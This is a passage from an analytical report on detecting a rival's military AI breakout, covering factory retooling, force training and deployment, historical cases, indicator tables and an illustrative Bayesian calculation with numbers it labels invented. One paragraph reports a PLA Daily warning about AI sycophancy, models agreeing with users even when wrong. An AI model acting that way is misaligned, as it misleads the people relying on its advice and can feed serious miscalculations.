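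To tell a military aircraft project from a civilian one, analysts should look for things that only one of them would need. An airliner needs a safety certificate, airline buyers and years of dealings with regulators, all of which leave public records. A combat aircraft may need a low radar signature, space for weapons and flights from a military test range. If a large new design has no airline customer and no application for certification, a civilian purpose is much less likely, although the project could still be an early experiment.

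The laboratory's civilian work can be useful evidence even if it has no military purpose. If the laboratory begins to finish airliner wings in half the usual time, its air force customers could probably have the same methods soon afterwards. The analyst should then shorten the estimated lead time for new military aircraft, but not report that a secret one exists. Even proof of a military project would not establish a breakout, because air forces regularly order new aircraft. The analyst should keep watching the laboratory, and the case for a warning would become much stronger if several military designs reached testing unusually fast.

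The lead times below are rough judgements, and the entries on prototypes and tests apply only to physical weapons.

| Observable | Likely source | Innocent explanation | Probable lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over two years, at least ten new designs in one weapon class reach testing, when four would be normal | Satellite images, photographs taken near test sites | Delayed projects finishing together, or rival companies competing for one contract | Physical: one year to several |
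| The interval between new designs of the same type falls by more than half, twice in a row | Test sightings, parades, arms fairs | Minor variants presented as new designs | Physical: one year to several |
| New designs pass into production after far fewer tests than usual | Airspace and shipping warnings, radar, satellite images | Tests moved indoors, or political pressure to finish early | Physical: months to two years |
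| Most specialists in one narrow field stop publishing but stay at their institutes | Scientific papers, conference programmes | New secrecy rules or a commercial contract | Cyber: months. Physical: years |
| A military institute receives a model that its developer has not released | Human intelligence, company staff | A trial of a future commercial product | Cyber: none to months. Physical: years |
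| Staff from a cyber unit repeatedly visit or work at a leading AI laboratory | Human intelligence, travel records | A security inspection, recruitment or an ordinary sale | Cyber: none to months. Physical: little bearing |
| One institute moves from small AI trials to large repeat orders for simulation computers and test instruments | Procurement and award notices, suppliers | Replacement of old equipment | Cyber: months. Physical: years |

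## Production retooling

A tested weapon design adds little to military power until factories can make it in quantity. Mass production takes buildings, machines and hundreds of workers, which are harder to hide than a simulation, so analysts can expect better evidence at this stage than at earlier ones. But factories also expand for many reasons unrelated to AI.

### What a factory needs

The quickest way to raise output is to run an existing plant more hours a day. *Reviving the Arsenal of Democracy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that buildings and machine tools may be usable for up to three shifts a day. A plant on one shift can therefore hire more people and build more without construction. If the plant is already at capacity, the manufacturer needs more floor space, tools and staff, and its suppliers probably do too.

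Machine tools and skilled workers often take longer to secure than the factory building. Denain and Rivière (2026) found in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or as little as six, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Advanced machine tools can take years to arrive, according to CSIS, and some must come from abroad. Chips can take six months, and a welder may need years to master the trade.

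Propellants and other explosive parts can take a year to source, according to Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026), and only one American company makes a key ingredient of solid rocket fuel. Sensors range from cameras, of which the world makes about seven billion a year, to missile seekers, which find the target and may contain parts that nobody sells any more. This happened with the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile that the United States ordered in May 2022 after 18 years without buying any. Engineers had to redesign part of the seeker, and most of the skilled workers had retired. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) reports that the first deliveries were not expected before mid-2026.

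Loidolt compared the Stinger with three other missiles that the United States sent to Ukraine. Between 2022 and 2024, production of the Javelin rose by 14 percent and that of GMLRS rockets by 40 percent, while PAC-3 MSE interceptor production more than doubled. The United States funded all of them quickly. The difference came from prewar orders, which had kept suppliers working and, for the PAC-3 MSE, had paid for a plant expansion that began in 2019. The most important preparations for a surge may therefore come years before it, and a rival with busy production lines can expand faster than one restarting an old line.

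Many of these tasks can run in parallel. Suppose machine tools take 24 months, propellant 12, the building 9 and staff training 6. If the manufacturer orders the tools on the first day, production can start after 24 months, and builders can wait until month 15 to break ground. Satellite images of the site would then give nine months' notice of production, while a record of the tool order could give two years.

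The table shows where each change might become visible. The observation sources are suggestions, and the times for extra shifts and assembly workers are rough judgements.

| Change | Usual time | Where it might show |
|---|---|---|
| More shifts in an existing plant | Weeks to months | Job advertisements, power use, full car parks |
| New building | China: 6 to 12 months. Most Western countries: two years or more | Satellite images, construction notices |
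| Conversion of a car plant | 6 to 10 months in the United States | Company filings, supplier contracts |
| Advanced machine tools | Up to several years | Trade data, export licences |
| Labour | Months for assembly work, years for some skilled trades | Job advertisements, training courses |
| Propellants and explosives | Up to a year | Satellite images of blast walls, suppliers' filings |
| Sensors | Short for ordinary cameras, years for a redesigned seeker | Supplier contracts, trade data |
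| Chips | Up to six months | Trade data, export licences |

Each source has a weakness. Customs figures for machine tools may not distinguish a buyer who makes gearboxes from one who makes missile fins. A military expansion can be hidden in a company's total spending. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* reports that BAE Systems' capital spending fell from £400 million in the first half of 2025 to £377 million a year later, although its American business planned to raise its capital spending by about 40 percent for the year, mostly to make munitions. Contract awards may come after production has started. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Pentagon and Congress were encouraging companies to build missiles before the government had signed final contracts.

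### German aircraft in the 1930s

In the 1930s Britain tried to work out how many aircraft Germany could build. The bodies assessing German power included the military intelligence directorates and a "semi-clandestine Industrial Intelligence Centre", according to the publisher's description of *The Ultimate Enemy* (Wark, 2010). *Air Intelligence* (Royal Air Force Historical Society, 1997) records that the Air Ministry had just under 40 intelligence officers to cover the entire world. The ministry's German section counted aircraft and units and estimated the factories' monthly output. It relied on attachés' visits, government announcements, published literature and secret agents, and had no comprehensive photographs of Germany.

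British intelligence first badly underestimated German rearmament and later greatly exaggerated it, according to a review of Wark. Germany's production figures suggest why both mistakes were easy to make. *Development of German Air Power, 1933–34*, an appendix to a British official history, shows that Germany built 368 aircraft in 1933, none of them combat types. It built 1,968 in 1934 and 5,112 in 1936, a 14-fold rise in three years. Combat aircraft production then barely grew, from 2,530 in 1936 to 2,561 in 1937. A forecast made in 1933 that assumed normal growth would have been far too low for 1936, and extending the new trend would have given a far too high estimate for 1937.

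Estimates of what the factories could do in an emergency were even less reliable. In November 1938 a member of parliament put German output at about 5,000 aircraft a year on a single eight-hour shift, and concluded that Germany could raise it to 15,000 "at any moment", according to Hansard (1938). The figure of 5,000 was about right, but reaching 15,000 depended on engines, metal and trained workers tripling along with the hours, and Germany did not build that many aircraft in a year until 1942. This was not an intelligence estimate, but anyone who judges capacity by counting factories could easily make the same mistake.

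Early in the war, British officials correctly judged that Germany could not produce enough aircraft and crews to sustain its front-line air force in a long campaign. But one official estimate from that period, of 5,350 operational aircraft excluding transports, was higher than any front-line total in the German figures before 1943.

Some of the most important changes produced nothing an analyst could count. In *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II*, Budraß, Scherner and Streb use the annual audits of seven firms, which together represented about half of German aircraft producers, to trace the wartime boom in production to two decisions made before the war. In 1937 the government replaced contracts that covered a firm's costs plus a profit with fixed-price contracts, which gave firms a reason to become more efficient. In 1938 it made manufacturers concentrate on a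 few types of aircraft. An analyst would have needed the contracts and production plans to anticipate the boom.

### Chinese missile plants

Photographs are much easier to get now. In November 2025 CNN's *‘A new arms race’* examined 136 Chinese sites for expansion between early 2020 and late 2025. It found that 65 of the 99 sites linked to missile production had expanded, as had 22 of the 37 bases belonging to the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear arsenal. Together the sites had gained more than 21 million square feet (about 2 million square metres) of floor space. The production sites grew almost twice as fast in the two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

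CNN's reporters needed documents to know where to look. They began by searching government notices for construction projects belonging to two state-owned defence companies. One notice mentioned a project in Shaanxi province belonging to a leading maker of solid-fuel rockets, and others gave its size and rough location. The reporters then found the site in satellite images, which already showed blast walls. Another site, in the mountains near Xi'an, looked nondescript from above, but a notice linked it to a missile company and to a university under US sanctions. The reporters probably could not have identified its purpose from the images alone.

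Floor space is an imperfect measure of missile output, because a new building may replace an old one or stand empty, and the sites CNN examined included research and testing centres. Still, the expansion fits a Pentagon estimate that the Rocket Force increased its supply of missiles by 50 percent in the four years to December 2024.

Neither the German nor the Chinese case shows AI as the cause. Germany expanded its aircraft industry before electronic computers existed. The experts CNN interviewed cited Taiwan and the lessons of Ukraine, and the investigation does not mention AI. A factory built for AI-designed missiles could look the same from above as any other missile factory, so an analyst would need evidence from the conversion stage to connect the factory to AI.

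### Clear products, unclear motives

Some structures have very few uses. Images of a Saudi missile plant taken between April 2025 and September 2026 show a new building that two American researchers think contains casting pits, wells in which workers pour fuel into a rocket motor's casing and let it harden (*Saudi expanding missile factory to build long-range, more powerful missiles*, 2026). A casting pit is a much more specific indicator than a data centre or a shortage of published papers. Other buildings are harder to interpret, such as an annex at a North Korean missile factory that analysts were unsure about (Höller, *Mysterious annex at North Korean missile plant has analysts puzzled*, 2025).

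Even when analysts can tell what a rival is producing, they may not know why it is producing more. A Chinese analyst watching the United States in 2026 would have seen the Pentagon's request for Tomahawk missiles rise from 57 to 1,049 in one year, and its request for PAC-3 MSE interceptors rise from 341 to 3,203. Listed companies with new munitions agreements reported a 31 percent rise in capital spending, although some of that was for civilian products. Wars in Iran and Ukraine had depleted American stocks, which explains most of this without any AI breakout. An indicator list that treated factory growth alone as grounds for a warning would have raised a false alarm.

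Commercial growth can be just as fast. *China Can Now Build 5,000 Satellites a Year as Space Ambitions Grow* (2026) reports that China's commercial space companies can now make about 5,000 satellites a year, up from a few hundred three years ago. If "a few hundred" means 300 to 500, capacity has doubled every 9 to 11 months. The same plants could build satellites for internet customers or for the armed forces.

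Drones are the hardest case. Production of small piloted drones for the war in Ukraine began in workshops rather than traditional factories and rose above two million a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025. The Pentagon's main small-drone programme aims to field some 340,000 by the end of 2027, which is about eight days of that output. Most civilian drones would be poor weapons without changes, but a country with a large drone industry could build a large force by redirecting a small part of it. A car or robot factory with programmable machines might also switch products by changing its software and fixtures, with few signs visible from outside.

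Analysts can look for goods that don't reach civilian buyers. If a company makes a million drones, exports 600,000 and sells 250,000 at home, 150,000 are unaccounted for. They may be unsold stock, but that is less likely if the gap keeps growing while customers wait for deliveries. Armed drones also need warheads, so new buildings for filling explosives would help distinguish a military order from a commercial one, unless the rival can arm the drones with shells it already has.

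### Could AI make industry grow much faster?

All these lead times assume that people build and run the factories. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AI able to do all human cognitive work could also control robots, and that industry could then double its output roughly every year. A $30,000 robot doing $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

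Binder's main point is that a shortage of workers holds back growth today. Building a factory that nobody can staff makes little sense, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. If factories could make their own workers, most output could go into more factories and robots. To estimate how fast the economy could then grow, Binder used 2017 US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. If productive capacity grows continuously at a rate *g* per year, it doubles in ln 2/*g* years, so a rate of 0.7 gives a doubling time of about one year. With construction delays included, the doubling time stays well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

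The military effect would be large. If production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A later part of Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, allows for better production methods and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. At that rate, a two-year head start would mean 8 to 64 times the production.

These are maximum rates for an economy that has already automated all its physical production. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current AI systems were not close to having the necessary ability. Even if they had it, he expects overall production would take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation about four, because today's economy has few robots and the wrong mix of machines. A comment alongside Forethought's interview with Binder makes the fair objection that his analysis shows such growth is possible but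 gives very little indication of how likely it is. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 economic indicators, finds no decisive evidence that explosive growth has begun.

Denain and Rivière give a better guide to the next few years, though they assume ordinary engineers and managers are in charge. They estimate that sudden demand, as in wartime, has multiplied the annual growth factor of production by about 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter production, for example, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold in the Second World War. The supply of components also limits production. The world makes enough precision reducers, the gear units in a robot's joints, for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is about 30 times the number built in 2025, but far too few to staff a national economy.

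An industrial explosion across a whole country would be hard to miss, because it would need new power stations, mines and millions of robots. A rival that automated only a few arms plants, using robots from its civilian industry, could give much less notice. Photographs would also go out of date faster. If a plant's capacity doubled every year, a six-month-old picture would show only about 71 percent of its current capacity.

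### Proposed indicators

These entries apply only to physical weapons, and their rough lead times assume that people still do most of the work.

| Observable | Likely source | Innocent explanation | Probable lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapons maker orders far more advanced machine tools than its known products require | Trade data, export licences, tool suppliers | Replacement of old machines, or stockpiling before sanctions | Two to four years |
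| Suppliers sign large contracts for parts of a weapon that is still in testing | Company filings, award notices | Early purchase of slow items, or political pressure | One to three years |
| Casting pits, blast walls or explosives-filling buildings appear at several plants within a year | Satellite images, construction notices | Replacement of stocks used in a war, or a civilian space programme | One to three years |
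| One country's firms reserve most of the supply of a scarce component, such as robot reducers | Component makers, trade data | A commercial robot boom | One to two years |
| A weapons plant goes from one shift to three within a few months | Job advertisements, vehicle counts, power use | An export order or a backlog | Months to a year |
| For six months, a drone or vehicle maker's output exceeds its exports and home sales by far more than usual | Production statistics, trade data, registrations | Unsold stock or poor statistics | None to months |
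| Civilian buyers wait much longer for drones, motors or batteries while the factories stay busy | Distributors, retail prices, foreign customers | A rise in demand or a parts shortage | None to months |

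## Training and deployment of forces

In the fifth stage, a rival's armed forces form units that can fight with the finished equipment. Delivering the equipment is not enough. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2026 that a programme to give American soldiers augmented-reality headgear had produced thousands of sets but no operational capability after three attempts in eight years. Evidence from this stage can point very specifically to military use, because few civilian activities look like an army learning to use a new weapon, but most of it appears late.

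### From equipment to a force

An army that receives 500 attack drones also needs doctrine, an agreed view of what the drones are for and how to use them alongside artillery, aircraft and infantry. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Replicator programme delivered drones without new doctrine, which left units with no guidance on how to use them.

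The drones also have to go to units that can use them. American infantry brigades valued the Shadow drone for reconnaissance. The US Army later paired it with Apache attack helicopters, but the Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the helicopters could. A former operator told Steckler that aviation units saw it as "just a liability".

Training times for drone operators vary widely. US Army operators of larger drones train for at least a year before flying real missions. Ukrainian soldiers say that a pilot of a small first-person-view (FPV) drone, steered through its camera, needs about three months to become minimally effective. A new US Army course on small drones lasts three weeks, and nobody yet knows whether its graduates could cope with a battlefield like Ukraine's.

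Maintenance and communications problems can stop a trained unit from fighting. In Ukraine, the catapults that launch medium and large drones break after about 20 launches, so launching 500 such drones once each would use up about 25 catapults. Hundreds of systems share the airwaves at the front, where they jam one another and are sometimes lost to friendly fire. Armies hold large exercises partly to find such problems before a war, and outsiders can watch these exercises.

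Forces also need permission to fire. American pilots recall waiting about five minutes for it in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A rival could cut such a delay with a single order that no outsider sees.

### Parades, demonstrations, trials and routine use

A capability is in operational use when ordinary units rely on it for their normal missions and can keep it working without help from its makers. This is stricter than the American milestone of initial operational capability, which, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), usually means that a system is available in its minimum useful form and that some units have received it and can operate and maintain it. Officials can also declare the milestone before all its requirements are met. The US Air Force did so for its KC-46A tanker in October 2024, when the programme had yet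 to make all the required assets available.

China's Victory Day parade in September 2025 included uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous jets designed to fly beside piloted aircraft, according to *China's AI Arsenal* (2026). From the parade, an analyst could conclude that China wanted foreigners to see these systems, and could measure them from photographs, but could not tell whether any unit knew how to use them.

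*Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (Defense News, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Chinese state television showed one soldier supervising some 200 autonomous drones. The test is evidence of real progress in controlling swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate with one another. Because a demonstration shows only that something works at least once, in conditions its organisers chose, the test is weak evidence of how a swarm would perform against jamming or after losing half its drones.

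Trial units are harder to interpret, because armies often praise their own experiments. The US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones from 2014 to 2025. In 2024, months after announcing the end of the pairing, it was still publishing papers on how well it worked. Yet some units had left their Shadows behind when they went to war. A foreign analyst would have learned more from the equipment those units took with them than from anything the Army published.

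Routine use leaves a record of missions, losses and replacements. Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said drones account for 95 percent of the country's battlefield strikes. Fedorov was campaigning for more robots, so the figure may be too high, but even a much lower one would show that drones had become an ordinary weapon.

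### How long adoption takes

Major American weapons take more than a decade on average to field. GAO found that 43 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes took an average of 132 months from their start to initial operational capability. Another 17 have not reached that point and are expected to take an average of 149 months. These averages leave out 15 programmes whose dates are classified or not yet set, and they cannot include programmes that never deliver. One satellite control system had been in development for 13 years when the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it.

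The count of 132 months begins when a programme does, so it covers design and production as well as training and is much too long as a lead time for the fifth stage alone. The transfer of American-made F-16 fighters to Ukraine isolates this stage better, because the aircraft had existed for decades. The United States agreed to the transfer in May 2023, and Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine took several more months to fly them consistently and suffered crashes linked to pilot error before then. Experienced wartime pilots therefore needed well over a year to adopt a proven aircraft.

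Simpler weapons can reach forces much faster. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a contract in the summer of 2025 for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. Copying an Iranian design helped. The Pentagon also has a rapid acquisition pathway meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years.

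A rival may not face these delays. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a 2026 publication from the US Army War College, argues that American acquisition cannot keep pace with China, which adapts by combining civilian and military industry, or with Russia, which adapts by learning in battle. American averages are therefore best treated as a slow estimate of a rival's timeline.

### The aircraft carrier and adoption-capacity theory

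The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It had the world's best battleship fleet and at first expected carrier aircraft to spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could attack by itself. In a US exercise in January 1929, the carrier *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched a mock air raid on the Panama Canal. Japan's carriers attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, 23 years after the invention and almost 13 after that exercise. An analyst could have anticipated this difference between the navies by studying their exercises, but not by counting ships in the early 1920s.

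*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) uses the aircraft carrier to distinguish technological innovation from military innovation, meaning a significant change in how a force organises itself and fights. According to Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the financial and organisational requirements of a military innovation govern how fast it spreads and how much it shifts the balance of power. The financial requirements depend on unit cost and on whether the technology has a commercial base. The organisational requirements depend on whether the innovation disrupts what the force sees as its main task or threatens the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

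An innovation that is expensive or disrupts existing habits should spread more slowly than one that is cheap and fits them, so states that manage to adopt it can stay ahead for longer. For breakout warning, the worrying case is an innovation that the rival can adopt and its opponents cannot. Horowitz thinks leading militaries often struggle with disruptive change because it is hard to argue for reform in a force that believes it is already ahead.

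The theory is hard to turn into a measurement. In his earlier work on suicide bombing, Horowitz used a terrorist group's age as a measure of its rigidity, and critics replied that size would be a better one. An analyst comparing two armies would face the same problem, with far more measures to choose from.

### Does organisational change set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a more general, non-military argument. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat such a bottleneck as the starting point for analysis, because institutions can sometimes reform it.

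The Cipher Brief applied similar reasoning to the armed forces in an opinion article in June, arguing that a lead of a few months in AI models means little militarily because forces take years to absorb the technology. The article also quotes Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, who thinks that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster. The two views are compatible, because if absorption is the slow step, a rival that shortens it gains more than one with a slightly better model.

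Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, but during the war it has done so in as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if something fails, "we simply stop using it", which is affordable when the weapon is cheap. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that the share of the Ukrainian National Guard's drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam, rose from about a fifth to 70 percent. The Ukrainian military believes it will need to innovate faster still, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*.

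Horowitz's theory explains part of this well. FPV drones are cheap and use commercial parts, and both Ukraine and Russia soon had them in huge numbers. His organisational requirement mattered too, since senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they seemed low-tech. The theory is less helpful for explaining how quickly a war can overcome such resistance. Front-line units wanted the drones, and the alternative was to lose more territory.

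Organisational change did set the pace in Ukraine, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, but that pace became very fast. Peacetime delays are therefore a poor guide to how fast a frightened or determined government could move. Ukraine still needed people, however. AI guidance modules were available for as little as $300 each, but Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because human pilots still outperformed fully autonomous systems.

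That may be changing. In a Ukrainian-language report for Radio Svoboda, Martyshchenko (2026) quotes a soldier who says AI can pick out a target a kilometre away before the operator sees it. This AI helps a pilot find targets, but that is still some way from running a mission without a pilot.

### Software updates to equipment in service

Updates to existing equipment are a different test, because the units, bases and operators are already in place. The US military's Maven Smart System helps staff find and process targets. According to an American intelligence official, computer vision raised the number of targets the system could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. This fits Horowitz's theory, since the update needed no new weapon and left the officers who approve strikes in their jobs. It also fits the organisational argument,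 because the Pentagon had been developing Maven since 2017 and had already done much of the slow work.

Faster processing did not produce a matching number of strikes. War on the Rocks reports 13,000 strikes over 38 days of the campaign against Iran, about 340 a day. Aircraft, munitions or approvals may have limited the number, or commanders may not have wanted more. Steckler adds that it was difficult to turn the bombing into favourable strategic results, so even a very successful update would not necessarily shift the military balance.

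People can also refuse or delay an update. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi militants in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed installing AI-based software because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Some updates don't work. THAAD, an American missile defence system in service since 2008, failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020.

### The Chinese military in 2026

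Analysts told Defense News that China is investing selectively in military AI. One project is an algorithm for the frigate *Qinzhou* that is meant to cover blind spots in air defence. Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University describes a "cautious official posture" and says Chinese academics admit in their writing that the country cannot currently close the overall gap with the United States. One Taiwan-based analyst, however, thinks China may already be ahead in drone swarms. In the same month as China's televised test, the head of a Ukrainian drone company called the state of swarming "overstated". His doubts deserve some weight because his company builds autonomous systems for a real war, although he was not commenting on China.

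In June 2026 *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, warned of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports the newspaper's concern that sycophancy could confirm officers' prejudices and cause tactical and strategic miscalculations. The article also said that the military was rapidly adding generative AI to command, intelligence assessment and wargaming. The warning is some evidence that the military is using these models, though a newspaper might issue the same warning about a few trials.

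A larger dispute is whether AI should replace commanders' judgement. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles. The number of articles stating that a human commander must make the final decision when forces use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. But total AI coverage also rose, from 967 articles to 2,513, so their share grew only from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Lim counted keywords, and he notes that an official newspaper shows what the institution endorses, not what officers privately believe.

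In January 2026 China placed two of its most senior generals under investigation. Lim describes them as the last top commanders with substantial operational experience, and he argues that Xi Jinping distrusts his commanders and hopes machines will compensate for them. This is an interpretation, and the purges could have other causes. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University also thinks that Chinese leaders value AI decision aids because most of their personnel have never fought. Inexperienced officers would benefit most from good advice, but they would also have the most trouble noticing when the advice was bad.

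The dispute matters to a warning analyst because it concerns authority to use force. If China allowed AI to choose and attack targets without a commander's approval, its existing drones could become more dangerous with no new equipment. Official writing might prepare officers for such a change, but a government planning a surprise could keep publishing its earlier reassurances.

### How an update could remove the warning

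New units, training courses and stocks of spare parts are strong evidence that a rival intends to use a weapon. They don't prove a breakout, since every modernising army creates them, but they rule out civilian explanations and often identify the weapon. By the time they appear, the rival has already designed and built it, so how useful they are as warning depends on how quickly the other side can respond.

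Suppose a rival needs three months to form a drone unit, six to train its operators and three to exercise it. Outsiders would have up to a year to notice the signs. But if the unit already exists, the rival could test new software for a few weeks and send it to every drone overnight. Outsiders would see only some test flights that looked like ordinary practice.

Autonomy could also reduce the amount of training needed. A force flying 20,000 drones at once with one pilot each needs 20,000 pilots on duty. If one soldier can supervise 200 drones, as in the Chinese demonstration, the force needs 100 supervisors, or 300 to cover three shifts. A rival could train that many people in one building. Experienced cyber operators might not need a new course.

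Hardware limits what an update can do. The best object-detection models that run on small onboard processors perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, and reasoning models take too long to decide. Analysts could therefore examine captured or exported equipment and list which fielded weapons have the processors, sensors and data links to accept a major upgrade. They should then estimate the rival's strength as if those weapons had already been upgraded, because they may not get a separate warning.

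The entries below are proposals, with rough lead times. Those for updates assume that the hardware is already in place.

| Observable | Likely source | Innocent explanation | Probable lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The armed forces issue training standards for a weapon that has appeared only in tests | Military journals, academy courses | Routine planning or academic debate | Physical: one to two years |
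| Several permanent units form around a system previously seen only in trials | Military press, personnel notices, satellite images | Renaming of old units | Physical: six months to two years |
| Drone schools several times larger than before train operators for one new system | Recruitment notices, satellite images | Replacement of losses or an older system | Physical: three months to a year |
| Ordinary units repeat a swarm exercise under jamming, far from the test range and without company staff | Intercepted signals, airspace warnings | A scheduled trial that may still fail | Physical: months |
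| Launchers, batteries and spare parts for weeks of fighting reach forward bases | Satellite images, transport records | A large exercise or new storage rules | Physical: weeks to months |
| The rival refits fielded weapons with processors far beyond what their current software needs | Captured or exported equipment, chip imports | The old chip is no longer available | Physical: months to two years |
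| Official writing stops insisting that a commander must approve attacks directed by AI | Military newspapers, published regulations | New editors or a change of propaganda theme | Cyber and physical: none to a year |
| A whole fleet of drones pauses for a few days, then flies in a noticeably different way | Radar, intercepted signals | A safety check or new flying rules | Physical: none to weeks |
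| A cyber unit moves to round-the-clock shifts and rehearses against copies of several foreign networks | Human intelligence, intercepted communications | A defensive exercise | Cyber: none to weeks |

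## Which stage gives the earliest reliable signal

Signs of a military AI breakout become stronger as it progresses, but the time left to respond shrinks. If the breakout requires new hardware, conversion is probably the first stage to offer signs that are both specific and reasonably early. This depends on how quickly the rival can move through the later stages, and it does not hold for a capability made entirely of software.

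### Measuring reliability

An early signal has a long lead time. A signal's reliability depends on its hit rate, which is the probability that analysts observe it if a breakout is under way, and its false-alarm rate, which is the probability that they observe it when there is no breakout. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio. A signal that appears in 60 percent of breakouts and in 60 percent of other cases has a ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence either way, however dramatic it looks.

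Bayes' rule combines this ratio with what the analyst already believed. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, writes the rule as R = P × L, where P is the odds before the new evidence, L is the likelihood ratio and R is the revised odds. In his example, troops are twice as likely to deploy to a border if war is imminent than if it is not, so L is 2. Odds of 1 to 4 would become 1 to 2, a probability of about 33 percent.

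Under this method, analysts judge only how likely each new report would be if war were coming and if it were not, instead of repeatedly restating how likely they think war is. Zlotnick thinks this frees them from defending their earlier opinions. He also cites research suggesting that people are better at judging single items of evidence than at combining many.

### An example with invented numbers

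The rates and lead times in this example are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. An analyst starts with a base rate of 5 percent (odds of 1 to 19) that a rival has a breakout under way. Signs from the five stages then arrive in order. The last column assumes that the signs are independent once we know whether there is a breakout, meaning that seeing one doesn't change the probability of seeing the next.

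| Stage | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Lead time | Probability from this signal alone | Probability after all signals so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model capability | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 36 months | 7% | 7% |
| Automated AI research | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 30 months | 12% | 16% |
| Conversion | 60% | 10% | 6 | 20 months | 24% | 54% |
| Production retooling | 80% | 8% | 10 | 10 months | 34% | 92% |
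| Training and deployment | 90% | 3% | 30 | 3 months | 61% | Over 99% |

After two signals, for instance, the odds are 1/19 × 1.5 × 2.5, or about 0.197, and the probability is 0.197/1.197, or about 16 percent. The conversion signal multiplies the odds by 6. It is the first signal to make a breakout more likely than not, with 20 months left, but only if the two earlier signals have also appeared.

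The trade-off is clearer in 1,000 hypothetical cases, 50 of which are breakouts. An analyst who warned whenever a rival had a frontier model would give 45 correct warnings and 570 false ones. Waiting for automated research would give 25 correct warnings and 190 false ones, and waiting for conversion would give 30 correct and 95 false. Waiting for training and deployment would give 45 correct warnings and about 29 false ones, but with only three months' notice. A high ratio is also not enough by itself, since an analyst who relied only on the fairly strong conversion signal would miss 20 of the 50 breakouts.

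The estimated probability of a breakout depends heavily on the base rate. With the same first three signals, a base rate of 1 percent gives a probability of 19 percent, and a base rate of 10 percent gives 71 percent. There has never been a military AI breakout, so we can't use past cases to choose between these base rates.

### Signals that share a cause

The signals are unlikely to be independent. A company that can train a frontier model already has the researchers, chips and software it needs to automate research, and it will probably try to do so whether or not its government has a military plan.

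Zlotnick traces this kind of problem to hypotheses that cover too much. "No invasion" can mean that a great power leaves its small neighbour alone, or that it threatens the neighbour without invading. After weeks of threats and military alerts, an analyst can rule out the first possibility. But a state that is only making threats might well move troops to the border too, so the troop movements have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and will look like obvious evidence only in hindsight.

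"No breakout" has the same weakness, because it covers both a rival with little AI and a rival with a booming commercial AI industry. Once analysts have seen a frontier model, only the booming industry remains plausible, and such an industry would probably automate its research anyway. Suppose that, among rivals with a visible frontier model, signs of automated research appear in 54 percent of breakouts and 45 percent of other cases. The second ratio is then 1.2 instead of 2.5, and the probability after conversion is about 36 percent instead of 54. (The table's false-alarm rate of 20 percent must also have been too low. If 60 percent of harmless rivals have a frontier model and 45 percent of those show the signs, the rate is at least 27 percent.)

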